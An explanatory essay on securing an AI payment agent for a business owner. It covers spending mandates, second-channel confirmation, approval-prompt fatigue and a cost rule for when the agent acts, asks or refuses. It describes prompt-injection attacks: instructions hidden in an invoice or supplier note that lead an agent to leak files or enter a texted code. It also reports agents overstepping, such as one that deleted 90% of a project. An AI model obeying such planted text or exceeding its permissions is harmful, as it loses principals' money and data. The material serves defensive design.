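If the user is present, the agent assembles a purchase and shows it on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls and no language model can alter. The user then approves that exact purchase, creating a closed mandate for one payee and one amount.

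If the user will be away, she signs an open mandate containing limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Before she leaves, the agent must state its interpretation of her request, and she confirms it with a fingerprint or something similar. When the agent later finds a purchase, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both mandates, and the companies handling the payment check that the purchase fits the limits. A merchant who is unsure can require her to return and approve the exact purchase.

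Mara's approval of an exact purchase is much stronger evidence of what she wants than an open mandate is. If she reads the screen, she knows who will be paid and how much. An open mandate lets the agent buy things while she is asleep, but it covers a range of possible purchases, and the agent decides which of them she wanted.

AP2 limits the risk by tying each open mandate to one agent's key and recommending the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. In the specification's sample, the mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant for one hour. The company that provides the agent signs this mandate, which AP2 permits as an alternative to signing with the user's own key. Its signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's approval.

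Some of the limits listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* work differently from what a user might expect. A "weekly" recurrence requires payments to be about a week apart. The "budget" is the total for the mandate's whole life and does not reset each week. To cap her weekly spending, Mara would need a new mandate every seven days, with recurrence set to "on demand" and her weekly limit as the budget.

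The units for amounts are also inconsistent. The text defines the limits of an amount range as whole numbers of cents, but one example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote Mara's $25,000 limit as 2,500,000 cents and another read that figure as dollars, her limit would become $2.5 million. Developers should test how their programs interpret amounts before relying on the limits.

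AP2's first version supported payment methods such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later. For a business that pays mostly by transfer, it is more useful as a design example than as something to install today.

### A credential for Mara

A cautious credential for Mara's agent might contain these terms:

- Payees: 12 known suppliers, each with a fixed account number
- Amount per payment: up to $25,000
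- Amount per week: up to $60,000 for all suppliers together
- Expiry: seven days after she signs
- Other agents: may read documents that Mara's agent sends them, but may not make payments

The account numbers are essential because AP2's examples identify a merchant by name and website, which a fake invoice can copy. Changing an account number therefore requires a new signature, as does adding a payee or raising a limit.

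The weekly limit has to cover all suppliers together. If each supplier has a separate budget, total spending can rise whenever one is added, even though nobody approved a higher amount. Dakota, a payments company whose customers can set similar limits for agents, gives this reason in its documentation for requiring an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee.

Suppose the agent pays $22,000 on Monday and $18,000 on Wednesday. On Thursday, it gets a request to pay a known supplier $24,000. The amount is under the limit for one payment, but it would bring the week's total to $64,000, which the credential doesn't allow. The agent asks Mara to sign for that exact payment.

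The 3 a.m. message fails two checks, because the supplier is not on the list and $48,000 is above the limit for one payment. The payment therefore needs Mara's own signature.

### Why limits are hard to set for a variable principal

For a steady principal, a credential like this might cover nearly every payment. Mara's genuine orders vary so much that any limits wide enough to cover them also leave room for an impostor. Suppose that, of her last 100 payment orders, 60 went to known suppliers for $25,000 or less and 15 went to known suppliers for more. Another 10 were small deposits of up to $5,000 to new suppliers, and 15 were larger payments to new suppliers. Only three of the 100 were above $50,000. Leaving aside orders that a weekly total would block, these invented figures give:

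| What the credential allows | Genuine orders that still need Mara's signature | Most an impostor could send to a new account in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Known suppliers, up to $25,000 each | 40 | Nothing |
| The same, plus new suppliers up to $5,000 each and $10,000 a week in all | 30 | $10,000 |
| Any supplier, up to $50,000 each and $100,000 a week in all | 3 | $100,000 |

The last column assumes that the agent accepts forged emails as genuine. The widest credential saves Mara 37 signatures compared with the narrowest, but it would allow the 3 a.m. payment. The middle option covers many small deposits and limits the possible loss to a known amount. She could reasonably choose it if ten fewer signatures are worth the risk of losing $10,000 in a bad week.

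Spending caps are the most dependable protection because they work however well the impostor imitates her. The maximum loss is roughly the weekly cap times the number of weeks before somebody notices. At $10,000 a week, a fraud that goes unnoticed for a month could cost about $40,000. The cap should cover any rolling seven-day period, because if the total resets every Monday, an impostor can spend one week's limit on Sunday night and the next week's a few minutes later.

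Short expiry protects better against a stolen agent key or a permission Mara has forgotten than against a single forged email, which can work as long as the credential is valid when the agent acts. If she shortens the term, she also has to lower the budget, because a new $60,000 mandate every day would allow $420,000 a week.

Separate grants for separate roles make better use of the regular patterns in Mara's behaviour. South and colleagues suggest different credentials for work and personal life, so that an assistant cannot use work credentials for personal matters or personal credentials for work. Mara could have one grant for restocking, one for deposits to new suppliers and one for her own travel, each with limits that fit its purpose. This helps only if the agent can't choose freely among the grants. Otherwise an impostor can ask for whatever the loosest grant allows, then whatever the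 others allow, up to the sum of all the caps.

Whether an action is allowed can also depend on what the agent has already done in the session. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that records an agent's actions and rejects prohibited combinations. With such a system, Mara could stop her agent from adding a supplier and paying it in the same session, even if each action is allowed separately.

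Quick renewal probably suits a variable principal best. Before a trade fair, Mara can sign a grant that covers new suppliers for 48 hours and then return to her usual limits. She gets wide authority when she expects to need it, not all year. Renewal has to require her key, because an impostor who can't get a payment through will ask for higher limits instead. It also has to be rare enough that she reads what she signs. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many requests start approving them without checking them properly.

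These measures work best together. Mara could keep a narrow grant for known suppliers, add a small allowance for deposits, and sign a wider grant for each trip, with one cap on the total.

### What a valid credential does not prove

Suppose Mara has signed a trade-fair grant that allows payments of up to $50,000 to new suppliers, and the 3 a.m. email arrives on the first night. Every check passes because her signature is genuine, the grant was issued to this agent and has not expired, and $48,000 is within the limit. But none of these checks tests who wrote the email. The credential shows that Mara gave her agent this authority, not that she wants it used for this payment.

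The agent therefore still has to authenticate the instruction, and a wider grant should require stronger evidence. An unsigned email might be enough for a $900 payment to a supplier Mara has used for years. Under the trade-fair grant, the agent should accept only an order she has signed.

A valid credential also doesn't show that the agent has understood the limits as Mara meant them. If the grant covers "deposits", she may mean a single payment of a third of the price. An agent could pay the full price in three parts, call each one a deposit, and stay under the limit every time. Software can check the amount and the payee, but it can't check whether a payment is what she meant by a deposit unless the rules define the word.

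Mara may be liable for such a misunderstanding. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for actions that an outsider reasonably believed she had authorized, even if she hadn't. South and colleagues note that it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents, but they describe a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. A signed credential makes it easier to prove what Mara allowed, and a supplier who relied on it in good faith could use it against her. She should keep her original plain-language instructions with the signed rules, so she can at least show where the two differ.

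## Confirming an instruction through a second channel

Even with a valid trade-fair grant, Mara's agent doesn't know whether she wrote the 3 a.m. email. If it replies to the email to ask her, the reply might reach an impostor. Out-of-band confirmation means checking an instruction with the principal over a separate channel from the one it arrived on. The agent could ask Mara through an app on her phone, for example, where an impostor who has only her email password can't answer.

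Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 deployed agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions as they come up. These prompts can catch an agent's mistakes, but a prompt in the same window as the request can't expose an impostor, because it goes to whoever made the request.

### The procedure

The gateway between the agent and the bank should run the confirmation, because nobody can talk it into skipping a step. It does five things:

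1. It holds the action. The gateway saves the supplier's name, account number, amount and currency, and sends no money. The agent also avoids related steps that are hard to undo, such as telling the supplier that payment is on its way.
2. It contacts Mara at an address she registered beforehand, such as the app on her enrolled phone.
3. It shows her the exact action it will carry out if she agrees.
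4. It collects an answer that applies to this action only.
5. If she doesn't answer in time, it follows a rule that she chose in advance.

The registered address matters because a careful impostor will offer his own way of checking ("my phone's broken, call me on this number to confirm"). The agent has to ignore that number and use the registered one. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) treat a change of registered phone number as the addition of a new authenticator, so changing the number should take as much proof as enrolling a new key.

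For payments, silence should mean no. If it meant yes, an impostor would only have to write while Mara was asleep.

### What makes two channels independent

Two channels are independent if taking over one doesn't make it any easier to take over the other. The chance that an impostor can both send the instruction and confirm it is:

- P(controls both) = P(controls email) × P(controls phone, given that he controls email)

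Suppose an impostor has a 1 in 100 chance of getting into Mara's email in a given year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of controlling her phone. If the two are independent, his chance of controlling both is 1 in 100,000. But suppose her phone app lets people reset a forgotten password by email, and half of those who break into her email notice this and reset it. His chance of controlling both is then about 1 in 200, even though she appears to have two separate channels.

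Several common arrangements have this kind of weakness:

| The instruction arrives by | The agent confirms by | Why the confirmation may add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A second email account | Its reset link goes to the first account |
| Email | Company chat | Both use the same login |
| Email | The phone number in the email's signature | The sender chose the number |
| Email | An internet phone number | An intruder can reset the phone account by email |
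| Email on a laptop | Text messages that also appear on the laptop | Malware on the laptop can read both |
| Email | A call to the office | The assistant who answers has seen only the same email |

NIST bars email as an out-of-band channel because a password alone may open the mailbox and because attackers can intercept or reroute messages. It allows calls and texts over the ordinary phone network but restricts them, and it advises checking first for warning signs such as a new SIM card or a number that has moved to another provider. That check would work badly for Mara, who may change SIM cards whenever she travels. An app that holds its own key would suit her better because it works the same on any network.

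NIST used to prohibit internet phone numbers for this purpose, but its *Change Log* records that it has dropped the ban. Whoever sets up Mara's agent therefore has to find out how she would recover such a number if she lost access to it.

NIST allows both channels to run on one device, as long as the device doesn't leak information from one channel to the other without the user's participation. Mara could then write an order and confirm it on the same phone, but so could a thief holding the unlocked phone.

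The agent can also connect two channels that are otherwise separate. If it reads Mara's text messages as well as her email, it can see a code sent by text, and an attacker could hide instructions in an invoice telling it to enter that code. The confirmation should therefore travel between the gateway and Mara's phone over a connection the agent can't read.

### Codes that the principal has to carry across

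NIST's method links the two channels with a short random code that the user must copy from one to the other. She can receive the code on her phone and type it into the session where she made the request, or she can see the code in that session and type or scan it into the phone app.

Many systems used a third method, which showed the same code in both places and asked the user to tap "approve" if they matched. NIST no longer accepts it, because people tap without comparing. Letting the user pick the right code from a short list isn't enough either, since she might guess.

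For an emailed order, the agent could put the code in its reply and require Mara to enter it in the phone app. If she wrote the email, she opens the reply and copies the code. If an impostor wrote it, her phone wakes her with a request for a code she hasn't seen, so she can't approve the payment by tapping the screen half asleep. The impostor can read the code but doesn't have her phone. Sending the code to her phone and having her email it back would be worse, because the impostor could read her reply.

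The impostor's best remaining move is to ring Mara, pose as her bank and read the code out to her. NIST accordingly warns that out-of-band authentication is not resistant to phishing. It also sets some limits that help against guessing and reuse:

- A code needs at least six digits.
- It works once and expires within ten minutes.
- The system has to limit failed attempts and should limit how many notifications it sends.
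- A locked phone should not display the code.

NIST wrote these rules for logging in, so a correct code doesn't show that Mara has read the amount.

### One exchange, step by step

A gateway can use an existing standard for the conversation with Mara's phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a method usually known as CIBA. It lets a program that knows who a user is ask her identity provider to get her approval on her own device. The original examples include a bank teller who wants to authenticate a customer at the counter. For Mara's payment, the exchange would go like this:

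1. The gateway proves its own identity to the provider and sends a request. The request identifies Mara, states what kind of access the gateway wants and may include a short "binding message" for her to see.
2. The provider checks the request and immediately returns a request ID, an expiry time and the shortest permitted gap between enquiries. In the specification's example, the request lasts 120 seconds and the gap is 2 seconds.
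3. The provider contacts Mara's phone. She proves who she is, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
4. Meanwhile, the gateway uses the request ID to ask for the result.
5. If she has approved, the provider sends the gateway signed tokens, and the request ID stops working.

The gateway has to handle each possible reply differently:

| Reply | What it means | What the gateway should do |
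|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | Mara hasn't answered | Keep waiting |
| `slow_down` | She hasn't answered, and the gateway is asking too often | Wait at least 5 seconds longer between enquiries |
| `access_denied` | She refused | Cancel the payment and stop asking |
| `expired_token` | Time ran out | Send no money and keep the payment on hold |
| Signed tokens | She approved | Check the payment against what she approved, then send it |

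The basic standard covers who the user is and what kind of access she grants, which is too vague for a bank transfer. Tonge, Heenan and colleagues (2019), in *Financial-grade API*, a draft profile of CIBA for financial services, require the gateway to sign each request and limit a request's life to 60 minutes. Their sample request includes an exact payment of £165.88, with the payee's name and account number. Mara's version might contain:

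```json
{
  "scope": "openid payments",
  "login_hint": "customer-4471",
  "binding_message": "W4SCT",
  "requested_expiry": "600",
  "payment_intent": {
    "amount": "48000.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "creditor_account": {
      "identification": "004177150",
      "name": "Northgate Textiles"
    }
  }
}
```

The binding message is CIBA's weak point. Mara is supposed to check that the code on her phone matches the one on the device where she made the request, a kind of comparison NIST has since rejected. Tonge and colleagues saw part of the problem in 2019. If a fraudster started a similar request at the same moment as a genuine one, only a careful comparison would tell them apart. They suggest scanning a QR code instead, which would also satisfy NIST. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires the binding message to state the request's purpose in readable words. This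 helps Mara understand the request, but an impostor can also state a readable purpose.

In *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, Kasselman, Fett and Skokan explain that nothing technical connects the device that starts a CIBA request to the phone that approves it. The user therefore has to judge where the request came from, which they think most users are poorly equipped to do. They want the system to check, where possible, that the two devices are close together, for instance by Bluetooth. That would work if Mara gave her orders through an app on her laptop, but an email gives the gateway no device to check.

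*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, applies CIBA to AI agents. Before an agent goes beyond what its user has already authorized, it triggers an approval request to her registered device. The server keeps an unalterable record of what she agreed to, for at least 90 days. This record would help Mara, who may not remember in March what she approved in January.

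### Repeated prompts

An attacker who can trigger approval requests can keep sending them until the principal gives in. In a September 2022 security update, Uber described an attacker who had a contractor's password and repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the attacker got in when the contractor eventually accepted one.

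Kasselman and colleagues recommend limiting the number of prompts but note that this doesn't stop a patient attacker who sends only a few. A limit also lets an impostor use up Mara's prompts for the day, leaving her unable to confirm a genuine order. She should therefore always be able to open the app without a prompt and see a list of waiting orders. After one refusal or two unanswered prompts, the gateway could stop sending notifications about an order but keep it on the list.

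CIBA offers another defence called a user code, a secret the user must supply before the provider will send anything to her phone. It works if Mara types the code into a secure app along with her order. She shouldn't put it in an email, since anyone reading her mailbox could then use it to trigger prompts on her phone.

### Cloned voices

A phone call can mislead people because they trust a voice they know. In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to fraudsters after a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the fraudsters had used AI to imitate the voice. When they later asked for a second payment, the British executive became suspicious, partly because the call came from an Austrian number.

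In that case the fraudsters rang the victim. If he had hung up and dialled the chief executive's usual number, he would probably have reached the real chief executive. The evidence in a call-back comes from the number dialled. The voice adds little, because an impostor who has diverted Mara's number to his own phone can also answer with a clone of her voice. For a large payment, the agent should use the call only to get Mara's attention, and she should then confirm in the app.

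Impostors can also phone the principal. Kasselman and colleagues describe a caller who poses as the customer's bank and triggers a series of fraudulent transactions, which she correctly refuses. After appearing to help her stop these frauds, he says that her money is in danger and that she must approve a transfer to a new, safe account. The prompt for any payment to a new account could warn her that no bank will ask her over the phone to approve one.

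### When the summary and the action differ

Mara may approve a prompt after reading it carefully and still pay the wrong account if the gateway carries out something other than what she saw. This can happen if a language model writes the prompt and leaves out a detail, or if an attacker changes the payment after she approves it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the real tool, file and recipient as the system recorded them, never the agent's paraphrase, and checking again if anything changes after the review.

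The gateway can do this in four steps:

1. It saves the payee, account number, amount and currency, and calculates a hash of them.
2. Ordinary software turns the same saved fields into the text on Mara's screen.
3. Her phone signs the hash along with her answer.
4. Just before paying, the gateway recalculates the hash from the payment it is about to send. If the two differ, her approval doesn't count.

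An accurate description of an action can still omit facts the user needs to judge it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, which looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted. In Mara's case, a prompt could show the correct account number but leave out that it came from an attachment and that she has never paid it before.

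### How closely people read prompts

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what was being measured.

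Only 143 people, or 13.6%, stopped the command. People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but people who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which could contribute to the drop.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own money. Even with these caveats, the gap is too large to conclude that a prompt reliably stops a bad action.

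In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a single small step. The figures don't measure vigilance directly, since most of the prompts were probably for safe commands and people may reject a plan because they want something done differently.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help by assigning 80 volunteers to four versions of a prompt, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged six safe requests and six that broke the user's rules.

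| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

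The researchers give uncertainty intervals only for the difference between the last two versions. After adjustment, organising the facts lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points (95% interval: a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8) and legitimate approvals by 1.7 points (a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5). Both intervals include zero, so organising the facts may have made no difference.

The drop in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 24.2%, is much larger. Treating every decision as independent gives a rough interval of about 19 to 43 points for this drop. The true interval is wider because each person made several decisions, but richer prompts very probably helped. The same calculation for legitimate approvals, which fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, gives an interval from a 14-point fall to a 2-point rise.

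Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. But when a violation depended on a link across several earlier steps, the last two versions did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

### Recognising an instruction you never gave

Both experiments tested whether people can spot a bad action. Mara has to answer a different question, which is whether she gave the instruction.

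Mara's task should be easier in some ways. A tester needs to know what a command does, but Mara only has to remember whether she ordered fabric from a new supplier ten minutes ago. Her task could also be harder, because she gives dozens of instructions a day and forgets some of them, and a forged order can look too sensible to seem dangerous. Neither study measured this kind of memory, so the 13.6% shouldn't be used to estimate how often Mara would catch a forgery.

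Repetition probably has the same effect here. Someone who has tapped "yes" 50 times is neither searching her memory nor studying a command. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, which would keep people alert. Mara might see one forgery in a year, so her attention is likely to fade more than the participants' did.

The likelihood ratio measures how much Mara's answer should change the agent's estimate that an order is forged. Suppose one order in 100 of this kind is forged. If she confirms 5% of forgeries and denies sending 10% of her genuine orders, a "yes" cuts the chance of forgery to about 1 in 1,800. If she confirms 86% of forgeries, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and 97% of her genuine orders, a "yes" barely lowers it, to about 1 in 112.

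When a forgetful principal denies giving an order, the denial is weaker evidence of forgery than it seems. With the first set of figures, it raises the chance of forgery from 1% to only about 9%. Ten times out of eleven, Mara has forgotten the order or changed her mind. The agent should cancel the payment either way, but it shouldn't lock her out of her email every time she says no.

### Wording, frequency and timing

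A prompt that begins "You asked me to pay" has already answered the question for her. Someone who knows she is forgetful may well believe it. More neutral wording would be:

> At 3:04 a.m. New York time, your email account sent a request to pay $48,000 to Northgate Textiles, account 004177150. You have never paid this account. The account number came from the email. Did you send that request?

She needs more answers than yes and no:

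- I sent it, and I still want to pay.
- I sent it, but I've changed my mind.
- I didn't send it.
- I'm not sure.

The prompt should include an "I'm not sure" option that keeps the payment on hold, because without it a tired person will pick whichever button makes the prompt disappear. Choosing "I didn't send it" should also start a check of her mailbox for intruders. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, similarly suggests that tools should distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach.

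For the largest payments, the app could ask Mara to type the amount before it shows her the details. If she gave the order, she probably remembers the rough amount, and if she didn't, she can't approve it by habit. The check would also block some orders she gave but forgot, and nobody seems to have tested it, so she should use it only for payments where a forgery would do serious harm.

Prompts should be rare, because people who get too many tend to switch them off. Payments within her signed limits shouldn't trigger any. But the agent shouldn't treat her approvals as permission to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants wrote themselves stopped fewer overreaching actions than asking about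 each one did, so broader permissions aren't a simple cure for fatigue.

Grouping related payments might get Mara to look at them as she would a plan. At the end of a buying trip, the app could show her all nine deposits with a total. An impostor could hide a tenth deposit among them, so any account she hasn't paid before should have its own prompt.

The best time to ask Mara to confirm an order is soon after it arrives, while she still remembers giving it. The gateway can then wait before paying in case she changes her mind. If she often cancels orders within a few hours and a deposit is due at 5 p.m., the gateway could get her approval at noon and send the money at 4. Her approval should lapse at the deadline, and any change to the amount or the account should require a new approval.

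### When the principal doesn't answer

Mara will sometimes be out of reach when a genuine payment is due, such as during a flight from New York to Hong Kong, which takes about 16 hours. An impostor who has read her calendar can send an order just after take-off, so the agent should keep its checks in place even when she is unavailable and the matter is urgent.

Mara can prepare for times when she has no phone coverage. NIST requires systems that rely on the phone network to offer an alternative, since some people have poor coverage. Mara could keep her spare key on a device that works over aircraft wifi, or authorise her business partner to approve payments up to a set amount with his own key. If her signed limits allow deposits of $5,000 to new suppliers, the agent could pay that much and hold the rest. It could also ask the supplier for another day, using contact details it found independently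 of the email.

If Mara is asleep when the prompt about the $48,000 payment arrives, the code expires after ten minutes but the payment stays on hold. When she wakes, she finds the held payment in the app, and the gateway issues a new code if she says the order is hers. By then a genuine order would be several hours late, and she may lose the goods. Only she can say in advance whether that would be worse than losing $48,000 to a stranger.

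## Choosing when to act, ask or refuse

To set her agent's rules in advance, Mara has to compare the harm of paying a forged order with the harm of blocking a real one. Paying the forged order would lose $48,000. The harm of blocking a real order is harder to estimate, because some of it appears long after the refusal.

### What a false refusal costs

The most direct harm from blocking a genuine instruction is that the action happens late or not at all. If the agent blocks a genuine deposit, the supplier may sell the goods to someone else, or Mara may have to pay for faster shipping later.

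A refusal also takes up Mara's time, since she has to notice it, prove who she is and give the order again. Answering a prompt can be quick. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), some participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, taking about eight seconds per action. A prompt that wakes Mara at 3 a.m. takes more of her time than that, because it also interrupts her sleep.

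Refusals also reduce trust. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), a consultancy report for card issuers, points out that when a card fails, people often use another one and may keep using it. If Mara's agent blocks too many payments, she can log in to her bank and make them herself, without the agent's checks.

The most serious problem arises when people switch the checks off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks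 bypassed.

These users were avoiding questions rather than refusals, and some may have been working where little could go wrong. But Mara has a stronger reason to switch off a check that loses her a shipment than one that only asks her a question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, a user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

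### How often checks block genuine actions

Yan also built a program in which a language model sorts an agent's tools by what they do, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of rules that each ban one kind of action, the program stopped 4% of the tools that the rule didn't cover and missed 14% of those it did. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Many of the tools were deliberately hard to classify, so the error rates may be lower in everyday use.

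Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code has two stages, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports separate tests of each. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A slower model then reviewed the flagged actions, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more bad actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

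After a wrongful block, Claude usually needs only one retry, because it can look for another way to do the job. Mara can't retry a deposit after the supplier has sold the goods, so a false refusal rate that works well for a programming agent may be too high for hers.

Banks have checked card payments for much longer, but public figures on their mistakes are poor. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had had a valid payment declined in the past year. Javelin Strategy's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* estimates that one in 15 consumers were affected in 2017. Datos Insights estimates that false declines cost the card industry $213 billion worldwide in 2025. These consultancy estimates differ widely,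 and I would not base Mara's limits on any of them.

The best evidence comes from a test by Wedge and colleagues on real data from the Spanish bank BBVA. They gave a model over 200 features of each payment, many of them summaries of how the customer had used the card before. The model produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system on 1.85 million payments it had not seen. So a bank can avoid many false refusals by using a customer's history better, at least when it has millions of other customers to learn from.

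### Why irregular people pay more

Banks' fraud scores partly measure how far a payment departs from a customer's habits. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the French Observatory for the Security of Payment Means gives the example of someone who usually makes small purchases in shops. A large online payment abroad would look riskier from that person than from someone who often buys from foreign websites.

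An agent that checks for departures from habit will often flag a person with no settled habits. In the earlier example, the same threshold wrongly stopped 1% of a steady principal's instructions and 12% to 22% of a variable one's. If each places 50 orders a year and a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, the steady principal would lose about $1,000 a year and the variable one between $12,000 and $22,000. The average over all customers could still look good, because most people are fairly steady.

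The way banks train their models can make this worse. Fraud is so rare that developers sometimes discard most of the genuine payments to get a more balanced sample. The Observatory for the Security of Payment Means warns that the sample may then lack some kinds of legitimate payment, and the model will raise too many false alarms. The missing kinds are probably the rare ones, which variable principals make more often.

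Unpredictable principals can also lose more from each refusal. When Mara is travelling, her orders look strange, her deadlines are tight and she is hard to reach.

### A rule for choosing

The agent can choose between acting, asking and refusing by comparing what each would cost on average. The comparison needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Mara's payment |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the instruction is forged | To be estimated |
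| *L* | Loss if the agent carries out a forged instruction | $48,000 |
| *D* | Damage if a genuine instruction isn't carried out | $2,000 |
| *c* | Cost of interrupting the principal with a question | $2 |
| *m* | Share of forgeries that the principal approves by mistake | 5% |
| *u* | Share of genuine instructions that fail because the agent asked | 10% |

A genuine instruction can fail after a question because Mara is asleep, misses the prompt or has forgotten giving the order. The expected costs are:

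- act: *pL*
- ask: *c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*uD*
- refuse: (1 − *p*)*D*

Acting causes a loss only if the instruction is forged, and refusing causes one only if it is genuine. Asking always causes a loss of *c*, plus *L* if Mara approves a forgery or *D* if a genuine order fails.

Asking is cheaper than acting when *c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*uD* is less than *pL*. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives the point above which the agent should ask:

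- *p* > (*c* + *uD*) / [(1 − *m*)*L* + *uD*] = 202 / 45,800 ≈ 0.44%

Refusing is cheaper than asking when (1 − *p*)*D* is less than *c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*uD*, which gives the point above which it should refuse:

- *p* > [(1 − *u*)*D* − *c*] / [*mL* + (1 − *u*)*D*] = 1,798 / 4,200 ≈ 43%

If the agent couldn't ask, it would have to refuse whenever *p* was above *D* / (*L* + *D*), or 4%. Because it can ask, there is instead a wide range of *p* in which Mara decides.

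Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an earlier use of this kind of rule in LookOut, a Microsoft research program that estimated the probability that an email called for a calendar appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing; if it was in the middle, it asked the user; and if it was high, it went ahead.

Doctors use the same mathematics to decide whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formulas, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. If *c* is zero, these formulas match the two above, with Mara's answer as the test result.

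### Adding the behaviour score

The same reasoning shows when a behaviour score is useful. Suppose that one in 100 unsigned, urgent requests to pay a new supplier is forged. The steady principal's score catches 75% of forgeries and the variable principal's 5%, both with 1% false alarms. Bayes' rule then gives *p* for each case, and the rule gives the costs:

| Principal and score | *p* | Act | Ask | Refuse | Cheapest |
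|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, no alarm | 0.25% | $122 | $208 | $1,995 | Act |
| Steady, alarm | 43% | $20,690 | $1,150 | $1,138 | Refuse, narrowly |
| Variable, no alarm | 0.96% | $461 | $223 | $1,981 | Ask |
| Variable, alarm | 4.8% | $2,308 | $308 | $1,904 | Ask |

The agent pays or stops depending on the score when the principal is steady. With the variable principal, it should ask regardless of whether an alarm sounds, so it could do just as well without the score.

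For a variable principal, then, the agent should decide whether to ask based on the stakes rather than the score. If *D* stays at $2,000 and *p* at 0.96%, asking costs less than acting for payments above about $22,000. Mara could therefore have her agent ask about every first payment above that amount, whatever its wording or timing. If a refusal costs less when the payment is smaller, as it probably does, the agent should start asking at a lower amount.

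For the variable principal, the score affects whether the agent should act or ask only when the forgery rate for such requests is between about one in 1,100 and one in 220. Below that range the agent should act even after an alarm, and above it the agent should ask even without one. For the steady principal, the range is about one in 17,000 to one in 58, so the score is useful in many more situations.

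The steady principal's advantage also disappears if the impostor is a good mimic. The imitation described earlier cut detection to about 9%. At that rate, *p* would be about 0.92% when there is no alarm, and the agent should ask her too.

### When the answer changes

The next table changes one of Mara's figures at a time. The last column shows what the agent should do for a variable principal when no alarm has sounded, with *p* still at 0.96%.

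| Change | Ask above | Refuse above | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 43% | Ask |
| She approves 40% of forgeries | 0.70% | 8.6% | Ask |
| She approves 86% of forgeries | 2.9% | 4.2% | Act |
| Half her genuine orders fail after a question | 2.2% | 29% | Act |
| A false refusal costs $200 | 0.05% | 6.9% | Ask |
| A false refusal costs $10,000 | 2.2% | 79% | Act |

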